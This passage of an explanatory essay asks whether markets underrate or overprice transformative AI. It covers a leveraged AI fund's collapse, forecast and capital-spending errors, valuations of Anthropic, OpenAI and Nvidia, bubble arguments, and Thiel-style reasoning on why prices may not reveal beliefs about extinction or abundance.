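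The fund then became an example of the problem. According to Roytburg, it was borrowing three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. In July 2026 investors began to worry about AI infrastructure spending that had no clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting it to have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's public holdings at more than 10% below market value.

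The fund lost 67% that month. With three borrowed dollars for each of its own, a 17% fall in its holdings would have been enough to cause that loss. JPMorgan later withdrew its lending (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, 2026), and Aschenbrenner stopped borrowing and selling short. He still held the same view of AI but could no longer put as much money behind it.

This is good evidence that the limits are real, but it doesn't show that they keep AI share prices too low. The fund was buying AI shares with borrowed money, so it may have pushed prices above what other investors thought reasonable. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames conviction, which leads managers to concentrate their holdings and borrow until one bad month can ruin them (summarised in Knab (2026), *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*).

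Limits to arbitrage also explain less of the mispricing in bonds than they first appear to. The current owners of an overpriced bond can correct its price by selling, without anyone borrowing or selling short. A pension fund that expected transformative AI by 2035 could move its money from 30-year bonds into three-month bills. Some owners, such as insurers, can't easily do this because they hold long-term bonds to match payments they have promised decades ahead. But plenty of others could, and they would give up very little if they were wrong.

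### How forecasters did

If investors underestimate AI, other forecasters may have made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

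Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, and several were still much too low.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
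| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters, and Todd) | No |

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

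Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, but it reached that standard in 2025. However, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2021 review of 64 settled questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting too much progress.

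Superforecasters do not always predict slower AI progress than other groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median estimate of when AI would beat top human forecasters as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans, so even the superforecasters' estimate may prove too late.

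Todd's table shows that forecasters were badly wrong about what AI could do, moderately wrong about what customers would pay for it, and right that the wider economy would carry on much as before. The last row matters most to a bond trader, because a 30-year real yield depends mainly on the wider economy.

### Analysts' forecasts of spending

Wall Street analysts are closer than superforecasters to the investors who set share prices, and they have repeatedly underestimated capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average estimate implied growth of about 20% for the year, and Goldman Sachs notes that actual growth exceeded 50% both times.

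| Analysts' estimate | Expected | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in hyperscaler spending in 2024 | About 20% | Over 50% |
| Growth in hyperscaler spending in 2025 | About 20% | Over 50% |
| Alphabet's spending in 2025 | $58.7 billion | $75 billion (company's plan, February 2025) |
| Hyperscaler spending in 2026, as estimated at the start of that year | $540 billion | $777 billion |
| Alphabet's spending in 2027 | $82 billion | $301 billion (newer estimate) |

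The Alphabet figures come from S&P Global (2025) and Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the average estimate for 2026 rose by $127 billion to $667 billion within one earnings season, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the later total. According to figures in Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza*, analysts in August 2025 expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to raise their combined spending by only about $50 billion in 2026. Vanguard's count, which may cover a slightly different set of companies, rose by $361 billion.

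The forecasts for 2026 are stronger evidence of inefficiency than one large error, which could be bad luck, because analysts made them after missing by a wide margin two years running. The $540 billion forecast implied growth of about 31%, when spending had just grown by more than 70% on Vanguard's figures. People who use information efficiently should not keep making errors that are predictable from their previous ones, but by early 2026 a simple rule such as "add a third to the consensus" would have worked well for years.

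Still, share prices are a more direct test of what investors expect than analysts' published estimates. Analysts stay close to what companies tell them, companies prefer targets they can beat, and investors who know this may already have assumed higher spending. In May 2023 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion when analysts expected about $7 billion. Its shares rose 24% the next day, so investors had clearly not expected such a high forecast.

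Later surprises about spending are harder to interpret, because unexpectedly large orders are good for Nvidia but benefit Alphabet's shareholders only if the new data centres earn more than they cost. Doubt about those returns set off the July crash.

The direction of the errors may also be changing. The research firm TrendForce raised its estimate of 2026 spending by nine American and Chinese companies from $886.7 billion in August (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026) to $957 billion in October (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). But by November, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026), some Wall Street analysts were cutting their estimates, even though companies that rent out AI chips said customers were queuing for years ahead.

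### How the bets turned out

Aschenbrenner's fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 (TBPN Digest, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund is up 47% in H1*, 2025). By the end of May 2026 it had gained about 270% for the year and more than 1,000% since its launch in 2024 (Barchart, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness surpasses $20 billion*). It then lost 65% in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, 2026).

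These figures come from press reports and a letter to investors, and no audit of them has been published. The fund estimated the value of its private holdings itself until they were sold or listed. If the figures are accurate, people who invested at different times got very different results.

| Date of investment | Return to the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2024 | About +460% |
| Start of 2026 | +88.5% |
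| End of May 2026 | About −49% |
| End of June 2026 | −65% |

The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was at about 19,700 in mid-2024 and 21,000 at the end of that year. It was at 28,140 in November 2026, according to the prices alongside Thoelcke's article. That is a gain of 34% to 43% before dividends, depending on the starting date. Aschenbrenner's first clients did far better than the index, even after the crash.

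The fund's clients as a group did much worse than its first investors. The fund started with a few hundred million dollars, which an elevenfold gain would turn into only a few billion, so most of the $20 billion it held by June must have come from later investors. They joined after much of the rise and were invested during the crash.

It is hard to tell how much of the record is skill. Borrowing magnified both gains and losses, but borrowing to buy the Nasdaq-100 would have returned far less than 460%, so the choice of shares clearly mattered. However, the holdings were all versions of the same bet, that demand for AI hardware would rise faster than investors expected, so the record amounts to something like one very large correct guess. There is also a selection problem, since journalists write about this fund because it made 1,000%, and nobody has counted the funds that bet on AI in other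 ways and closed with little attention.

Aschenbrenner's published forecasts don't settle whether markets underestimate AI, since they were sometimes too high. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a March 2026 review that relied on Anthropic's Claude for most of the checking, calls AI revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the review was $60 billion. An investor who overestimates AI can still make a fortune if everyone else greatly underestimates it.

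The bet against bonds is easier to assess because we can calculate its result from yields. The 30-year Treasury yielded about 3.97% at the start of January 2023. By 23 November 2026 the yield had risen to 5.295% and $100 of that bond was worth about $81, so a trader who had sold it short would have gained $19. The trader would also have paid about $15 in interest to the bond's owner and earned about $18 on the cash from the sale, assuming an average short-term rate of 4.5%, for a total profit of roughly $20 before fees. Shorting 30-year TIPS instead, which is closer to what Chow and colleagues had in mind, would have made about $25 by late September.

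Over the same period, $100 in the Nasdaq-100 would have gained about $157 before dividends. After subtracting the interest on $100 of borrowed money, to make the two bets comparable, the index would have made nearly seven times as much as the short position in the ordinary bond. In September 2024, 20 months into the trade, the 30-year yield was back below 4%, and the short seller had gained nothing from the change in the bond's price.

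The bet on rising rates made money, but that is poor evidence that bond investors had underestimated AI, because the trader would have made the same $20 no matter why yields rose.

### Why a surprised market need not be irrational

Suppose the evidence in early 2023 justified a 20% chance that AI would progress as fast as it did, and investors priced in exactly that chance. Once the fast progress came, they would have seemed to have badly underestimated nearly everything, including test scores, revenue, data centres and chip shares, even though they had made no mistake. The questions in Todd's table and the estimates of cloud spending depend heavily on one fact, the speed of AI progress since 2023, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts.

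A fair test would measure whether investors reacted too slowly on average across many technologies, including those that disappointed. Nobody has done this for transformative technologies, and there may be too few of them for such a test. Analysts' repeated errors about capital spending are the best evidence that the market underestimates AI, because they could have learned from each error before making the next. Even so, those errors are stronger evidence about AI suppliers' sales than about people's wealth in 2050.

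Sceptics of fast economic change can accept the whole record of surprises without changing their view. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, calls AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone" in Farnam Street's interview *Benedict Evans*. The iPhone made Apple one of the most valuable companies in the world without any visible effect on long-term real interest rates. McFee points out that electricity and computing took decades to have their full effect, and estimates that AI will probably raise US productivity by around 3% over a decade. That is about 0.3% a year, which would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to the real rate by Halperin's rule of thumb, so if McFee is right, bond investors who ignored AI altogether made only a small mistake.

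It is too early to conclude that the sceptics are right on this point. A 30-year bond sold in January 2023 still has 26 years to run, and a technology's economic effects normally come well after the technology itself. McFee also calls the adoption assumptions behind the 3% estimate "highly speculative". Such estimates depend on a view of what AI will be able to do, and forecasts of AI's abilities have recently been years too slow.

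## The case that share prices already assume enormous AI profits

Many investors think the market makes the opposite mistake with AI shares, paying now for profits that AI companies may never earn. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in the largest initial share sale in history and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Yet it had made an operating loss in its most recent quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

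### What AI companies are worth

| Company | Market value | Latest quarterly revenue | Revenue growth | Value divided by yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion (19 November) | $96 billion | 106% in a year | 9 |
| Anthropic | About $2.16 trillion (early December) | $17 billion | 1,127% in a year | 32 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (November, private) | $10 billion | About 50%, apparently in a quarter | 31 |

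Yearly revenue in the last column is four times the latest quarter's revenue. Nvidia's revenue figure comes from Roytburg, Anthropic's from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and OpenAI's from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). For comparison, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion in November and Microsoft $3.8 trillion.

Anthropic's value has changed a lot in a short time. Nine days before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that the company hoped for a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion. Anthropic then sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.3 trillion by the same measure, or $1.5 trillion on a wider count that presumably includes staff shares and options. The price was back near $82 a few days after the listing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares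 Hit Record Intraday High* (2026) reported a close of $119.68 in early December, a rise of 46% in under two weeks. The shares joined a large-company index during those weeks, and index funds have to buy the index's members at any price, so some of the buying probably didn't reflect any view of AI.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June and was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By 19 November its value had fallen to about $1.95 trillion. Investors are also paying for rockets and satellite internet, so SpaceX's market value is a poor guide to how much they think xAI is worth.

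OpenAI, which is still private, announced in June that it had filed to go public, three months after being valued at $852 billion (ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026)). By September it was instead seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while investors were offering to buy in at $1.2 trillion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). In October it cut its target to $1.25 trillion, for a round that sources called a bridge to a public offering (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn*). It had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation by early November (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding*). A private valuation is weaker evidence than a share price, because a handful of willing buyers set it and sceptics cannot sell the shares short.

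Nvidia looks cheap beside the two AI developers. If it keeps about 55% of its revenue as profit, roughly as it has in recent years, it earns about $210 billion a year and trades at about 17 times earnings, close to the long-run average for American shares. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, traded at well over 100 times earnings in March 2000.

A company whose revenue has doubled in a year would normally have a much higher ratio, so investors must expect Nvidia's profits to stop growing or fall. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Nvidia is "so good that nobody believes it can continue". Nvidia could still be overpriced, because companies in cyclical industries often look cheapest just before their earnings collapse. But a critic has to argue that its current profits are temporary, since the share price reflects little beyond them.

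### The revenue that Anthropic's price requires

Anthropic's shares are a purer bet on future profits, since the company has hardly any now. A reverse valuation starts from the price and calculates how large the company has to become for buyers to earn a reasonable return. Suppose it pays no dividends and issues no new shares for ten years. The revenue it needs in 2036 is then

$$R = \frac{V(1+r)^{10}}{m \times k}$$

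where *V* is its value today, *r* is the yearly return that buyers require, *m* is the share of revenue it keeps as profit, and *k* is the price-earnings ratio at which investors will value it in 2036.

If investors require a 10% annual return, today's market value of $2.16 trillion must grow to $5.6 trillion by 2036. At a price-earnings ratio of 25 and a profit margin of 25%, that would require yearly profit of about $224 billion and revenue of about $900 billion. That revenue is 0.75% of today's world GDP of roughly $120 trillion, or under 0.5% of world GDP in 2036 if it grows by 5% a year in dollar terms. Amazon and Walmart, the largest companies by revenue, each take in roughly $700 billion a year.

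At the 2.1% annual inflation that bond yields imply, the $900 billion is worth about $725 billion in today's money. So buyers need Anthropic to match Amazon's current sales and keep a much larger share of them as profit.

This means growing about thirteenfold from the latest quarter's pace, or 29% a year for ten years. Few companies have done that, but Nvidia's revenue has grown about fourteenfold since the year to January 2023.

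The answer is sensitive to the required return, as this reference's own calculation shows:

| Required return | Value needed in 2036 | Revenue needed, price-earnings ratio fixed at 25 | Revenue needed, ratio adjusted for the required return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4.7 trillion | $750 billion | $370 billion |
| 10% | $5.6 trillion | $900 billion | $900 billion |
| 12% | $6.7 trillion | $1,070 billion | $1,610 billion |

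With a fixed price-earnings ratio, changing the required return by two percentage points changes the answer by less than a fifth. However, investors who demand higher returns in 2036 will also pay less for each dollar of profit. If Anthropic then pays out all its profits and they grow by 6% a year, the ratio should be 1/(*r* − 0.06), where *r* is the required return. That is 50 at a required return of 8%, but only about 17 at 12%. The last column allows for this, and its highest figure is more than four times its lowest. Two investors who agree on everything about AI could therefore still disagree about whether the shares are far too expensive, because they require different returns.

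Nobody knows what return investors should require from such a company. The risk suggests a high one, although some people may accept less because AI shares could pay off just when they lose their jobs to AI.

The required revenue also depends on the other assumptions. If competition limits the margin to 15%, it rises from $900 billion to $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic pays for computing by issuing 3% more shares each year, it rises to $1.2 trillion, because today's buyers will own a smaller part of the company. Using the narrower share count lowers the required revenue by about an eighth.

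### Whether the price needs transformative AI

A company with Amazon's sales and better margins would be a huge commercial success, but it need not transform the economy. Wages make up roughly half of world GDP, so Anthropic could earn $900 billion by selling companies a replacement for 1% or 2% of the work they now pay for. The economy would still be quite recognizable, so Anthropic's share price doesn't require transformative AI.

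The price doesn't rule out AI transforming the economy either, because it averages over many possible futures. Buyers might be nearly certain that Anthropic will become another Amazon, or they might see a 90% chance that it fails and a 10% chance that its revenue reaches $9 trillion a year, which could hardly happen without transforming the economy. Both beliefs give the same expected revenue. They would not give quite the same price, since money is worth less in a world that AI has made rich, but nobody could tell from the price alone which belief buyers hold.

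AI could also transform the economy without earning its developers large profits. Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic might leave them like the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. In that case the gains would go to the developers' customers as lower prices, and today's shareholders would do badly even though AI had transformed the economy as they expected.

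Competition also makes the valuations harder to justify together than separately. By the same calculation, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation requires about $520 billion in revenue. Together, the two companies would need $1.4 trillion in revenue, about thirteen times their current total, without either forcing the other to cut prices. SpaceX's shareholders also hope it will win some of that revenue.

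### What capital spending implies about growth

The bet made by the companies building data centres is easier to measure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses their spending to estimate how much growth managers expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies forecast $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Telecoms investment reached about 1.5% of GDP at the height of the industry's boom in the late 1990s.

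The method assumes that a profit-seeking company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so if it wants 2.7 times as much, its managers must believe that productivity has risen by the same factor.

The calculation runs as follows:

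1. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion in total, which has to pay for both expansion and wear.
3. If equipment jumps by a factor *x* in the first year and the companies then maintain it for three more, total spending is 620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 0.75*x*).
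4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *x* ≈ 2.7.

The required return cancels out because it affects the desired amount of equipment in the same way before and after the jump. None of the companies had issued formal guidance for 2027, but if spending stayed at its 2026 level, *x* would still be about 2.4.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds 5% to GDP by 2030. To get a larger gain, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

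| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| "Transformative" | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, not because the spending data implied it, and they point to how widely forecasts of AI differ. So only the 5% growth estimate rests on capital spending alone. It is well above the estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, but not far from McFee's 3% over a decade. Even Wachter and Wachter's middle scenario, with 20% by 2030, falls short of an industrial revolution.

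Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate AI's effect after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by roughly 7% a year after inflation. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI, which implies a 4% yearly chance of another boom. In the moderate scenario, AI then adds an expected 30% to GDP by 2050, with a range of 5% to 58% between the 10th and 90th percentiles. In the singularity scenario, it adds an expected 231%, with a range of 58% to 440%.

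The implied growth rate of 7% is probably too high, because American companies return at least as much money to shareholders through share buybacks as through dividends. If buybacks are worth another 1.5% a year, implied growth falls to about 5.5%. If investors also require a return of only 6%, it falls to 3.5%, a fairly ordinary forecast that leaves much less for AI to explain. The same two-point difference in required return greatly changed Anthropic's required revenue.

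In their model, expected growth is about 7% a year once AI dominates the economy. If people are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the risk premium on shares rises by about three points. If the model is right, bond investors could expect rapid growth from AI without real rates approaching the levels that Chow and colleagues calculated. Whether uncertainty about growth holds rates down that much is disputed.

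Capital spending is a noisy measure of belief in AI. A Federal Reserve note (2026) points out that the cloud companies' figures include projects unrelated to AI, and that the companies increasingly lease data centres. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but warns that the growth estimates depend on assumptions about market power and the chance of further booms.

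Competition is the more serious problem. If each company thinks it can win most of the market, together they will build far too much. Wachter and Wachter check this by assuming each company expects to be the sole survivor, and find implied productivity jumps ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These figures offer limited reassurance, because a manager who expects to take customers from four rivals will also want several times as much equipment, even if the industry as a whole is no more productive.

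The spending also provides very little evidence of what companies expect of 2050. Equipment that loses a quarter of its value every year has to earn back most of its cost within about four years, so a company that builds a data centre in 2026 is betting on demand up to about 2030.

### The argument for a bubble

Wachter and Wachter's assumptions also give a rough idea of how much the new equipment has to earn. They assume that investors in AI require a real return of 15% a year, so with another 25% for wear, each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year after running costs. By the end of 2027 the five companies will have added about $1,050 billion of equipment since before the boom, and that added equipment must earn about $420 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known sellers of AI, had combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, before any costs, in the third quarter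 of 2026. The comparison is loose, because Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising and the cloud companies have many other customers, but much of the revenue needed to justify the spending does not exist yet.

Some of the AI industry's revenue comes from money its companies have invested in each other. When Anthropic listed, seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of its shares. Several of them sell computing power to Anthropic or chips to its suppliers. Nvidia can therefore pay Anthropic for shares, Anthropic can pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft can use the money to buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia then reports a sale, although it has in effect exchanged its chips for shares in an unprofitable company. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and the chip sales that Anthropic's spending supports. In the late 1990s,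 telecoms equipment makers similarly lent customers the money to buy their products, and many of those customers went bankrupt.

The amounts are too small to explain the boom, though. Even if all $26 billion went to Nvidia within a year, it would be only 7% of Nvidia's sales. Other such deals exist, but most of the money for chips comes from the established businesses of very profitable companies. The dependence on a few customers is more worrying. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its commitments to supply OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which makes a profit.

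Debt and long contracts make disappointing demand for AI more dangerous. A company that builds data centres out of profits can stop building if demand disappoints, but one that has borrowed or signed a lease still has to pay. Anthropic's public offering raised enough for about a year of computing, but it has much larger contracts that fall due later and cannot be cancelled (Cirrone and Chu, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*). By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Oracle arranged $50 billion of financing in February.

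Earlier investment booms also went badly for many shareholders, even when the technology worked. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, though the country relied on its railways for generations afterward. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% after March 2000 and took 15 years to recover.

Wachter and Wachter draw a more hopeful lesson from American railways. The network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. About 63% of that track has since gone, but most of it closed decades later, after cars and motorways had taken the traffic. The comparison is weaker for AI shareholders than for the economy. A railway built ten years too early was still useful when demand arrived, as was the optical fibre laid in the 1990s, but an AI chip loses most of its value if it sits idle for four years.

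### The reply from revenue growth

The leading AI companies have plenty of paying customers, unlike many internet companies in 1999. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. According to EconoTimes, its typical customer spent about nine times as much as a year before, so the growth does not come only from new customers. Customers were still waiting for AI chips in November. If AI revenue doubled twice more, the two developers alone would take in more than $420 billion a year, which could happen soon at their recent pace.

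This is good evidence that people want AI, but it is less convincing as a defence of the share prices, because shareholders receive only what is left of revenue after costs. Anthropic's computing costs wiped out its profit in the quarter when its sales rose to $17 billion. Its growth also slowed. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. Investors are paying 25 times that yearly revenue for the company.

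Revenue growth therefore supports the prices of suppliers better than those of developers. Nvidia already earns the profits needed to justify its share price and only has to sustain them. Anthropic and OpenAI have to show that customers will pay more for their models than the models cost to run and replace, even when a rival offers something similar.

### Overpriced shares and an underrated future

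Someone can believe both that AI shares are a bubble and that markets greatly underrate transformative AI, because the first belief is about the profits of particular companies over roughly the next five years and the second is about how everyone will live over the next thirty.

Investors can be right about a technology and still overpay for shares in the companies that supply it, as they did with Cisco. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, because investors expected the internet to change the economy and Cisco made the equipment. The internet did change the economy, but Cisco's share price did not return to its peak until December 2025. Much of the profit went to companies that were small in 2000, such as Amazon, or did not yet exist, such as Facebook.

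AI could follow the same course. If transformative AI arrives in 2040 but revenue disappoints in 2028, companies that borrowed to build data centres might fail, and their shareholders would lose nearly everything. Firms that bought the failed companies' assets cheaply could then own the technology when it finally paid off. An investor who foresaw this would sell both AI shares and 30-year bonds today.

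The fund manager Vanguard holds a milder version of this view. Its December outlook, *AI exuberance* (2025), gives up to a 60% chance that US growth will reach 3% a year, well above most official and professional forecasts. Yet it expects US shares to return only 4% to 5% a year over the next five to ten years, almost entirely because of large technology companies. Vanguard argues that investors already expect very high earnings from those companies and tend to underestimate how much profit new competitors will take away. It prefers cheaper US shares and shares in other rich countries, since companies that use AI should benefit as it spreads.

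Vanguard's first choice, however, was high-quality US bonds, partly as protection in case AI disappoints, which it considers 25% to 30% likely. That makes sense if the best likely outcome is growth of 3%, but for someone who expects transformative AI, long-term bonds are among the worst investments. Long-term bonds did poorly in the forecast's first year because real yields rose, although one year is little evidence about a five-to-ten-year forecast.

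## The case that prices cannot reveal beliefs about extinction or abundance

A winning bet on human extinction pays out when the bettor is dead, and one on complete abundance pays out when the bettor has little use for money. Investors could therefore expect either outcome and never trade on it. If so, we can infer very little from low real interest rates and high share prices about whether investors expect extinction or abundance.

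The investor Peter Thiel made a general version of this argument in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", an essay published by the Hoover Institution (2008). Thiel defines an apocalypse as any future in which capitalism fails, including wars and crises that end in fascism or anarchy as well as a technological disaster that kills everyone. He argues that investors who prepare for such a future miss the gains that others make if it never comes, and have nothing to buy with their money if it does. A fund manager, on this view, has no reason to think about nuclear war, because there would be no funds to manage afterwards.

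### Thiel's $100 share

Thiel imagines a company whose shares will be worth $100 if globalization succeeds. He supposes that success has a one in ten chance and that the alternative is too terrible to consider. In theory, a share is worth $10. But it is worth $100 in every future in which its owner survives, so Thiel asks whether it might make sense to pay more than $10, perhaps as much as $100.

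Whether the risk of catastrophe lowers a share's price depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a catastrophe that would make all assets worthless, and that survivors would value a dollar as much as people do today. A share that will pay $100 if there is no catastrophe is then worth $10, and a safe bond that promises $1 at the same date is worth 10 cents. The share costs as much as 100 bonds with or without the risk, so someone who has already decided to save can ignore the catastrophe when choosing between them. The risk matters only to someone choosing between saving and spending. If savers refuse to spend more however frightened they are, the share will trade at $100 and the bond at $1, as if everyone were sure of surviving.

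Thiel goes further and suggests that extreme share prices, such as those of internet companies in 1999, may indirectly measure how unlikely a good future has become. His reasoning is that investors crowd into the few companies that would thrive in such a future. I doubt anyone could use prices this way, since they would be just as high if investors were simply confident. Thiel admits in a footnote that there is only one history of the world, so nobody can measure the probability directly.

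The price of catastrophe insurance can also leave out the worst disasters, even if insurers think them quite likely, because an insurer that charges too little still keeps much of its premium income in any future where its shareholders survive. Thiel argues that insurers more than recover their losses from an attack like that of 11 September 2001 by raising premiums. After a surprise nuclear explosion, the government would probably bail them out or let them off some of the claims, and after anything much worse there might be nobody left to make a claim.

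### Betting on transformative AI

Critics of the 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues turned this into an argument about interest rates. They imagined an asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The money has no value to whoever owns the asset on the last day before then, because they are about to die or become extremely rich. Nobody should therefore buy it the day before, unless they hope to sell it to a more foolish buyer. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the asset is worthless from the start, even if everyone is certain it will pay.

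An investor who expects transformative AI soon can still respond by spending more. But real interest rates depend on how much the whole world saves, roughly $30 trillion a year if people save a quarter of world GDP. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion in a year would reduce that by about 0.003%. Reducing it by 1% would take something like ten million people, each spending an extra $30,000 a year. The critics conclude that the real interest rate depends on what millions of fairly well-off savers believe, and that a few well-informed investors cannot change it.

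In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues mention a model in which households are short-sighted but traders in financial markets look ahead, so interest rates still respond to future growth or extinction. This answers the critics only if those traders can profit from doing so.

### Profiting before the event

One of two strategies Chow and colleagues suggest is to bet that real rates will rise by selling long-term government bonds short. If other investors later expect transformative AI, yields rise and the trader can buy the bonds back at a lower price while money is still useful. They estimate that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. That estimate assumes prices fall linearly as yields rise, but the fall slows at higher yields. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise from 1.6% to 4.6% would lower the price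 by about 44%, which is still a large profit for the short seller.

Proponents of the trade accept that it fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors have changed their minds. But someone who refuses the trade for this reason must believe both that the takeover would be very sudden and that investors would not see it coming.

A trader doesn't need much warning for the profit to be useful. Suppose someone who normally spends $100,000 a year makes $1 million from the trade, and values consumption as in the two-state example. The table gives this reference's own calculation of how useful the profit is, depending on how long the trader has to spend it.

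| Time left to spend the profit | Spending rate, compared with normal | Value of the profit, compared with having ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 times | 100% |
| 5 years | 3 times | 79% |
| 1 year | 11 times | 35% |
| 1 month | 121 times | 6% |

With a year's warning, the profit keeps about a third of its value. With a month's warning, it is worth very little, because nobody can enjoy spending an extra $1 million in a month nearly as much as spending it over ten years.

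The trader also has to be able to hold the position until other investors change their minds. One commenter on the essay worried that the few investors who are open to the idea might sell their bonds early while everyone else remains sceptical for years. Traders who foresee this may never make the bet. Another commenter pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people know the arguments about AI, does not make bets on interest rates that could last several years. These problems add to the ordinary limits to arbitrage, because a trader who expects transformative AI cannot count on the market eventually agreeing with them.

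An economic boom on its way to 30% growth would show up in company revenues and official statistics, probably for years, so bond investors would have time to react. A sudden extinction might give no warning. The reply is therefore much stronger for abundance than for extinction, and a low real rate is better evidence that investors do not expect a visible boom than that they do not fear a sudden catastrophe.

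### Borrowing without expecting to repay

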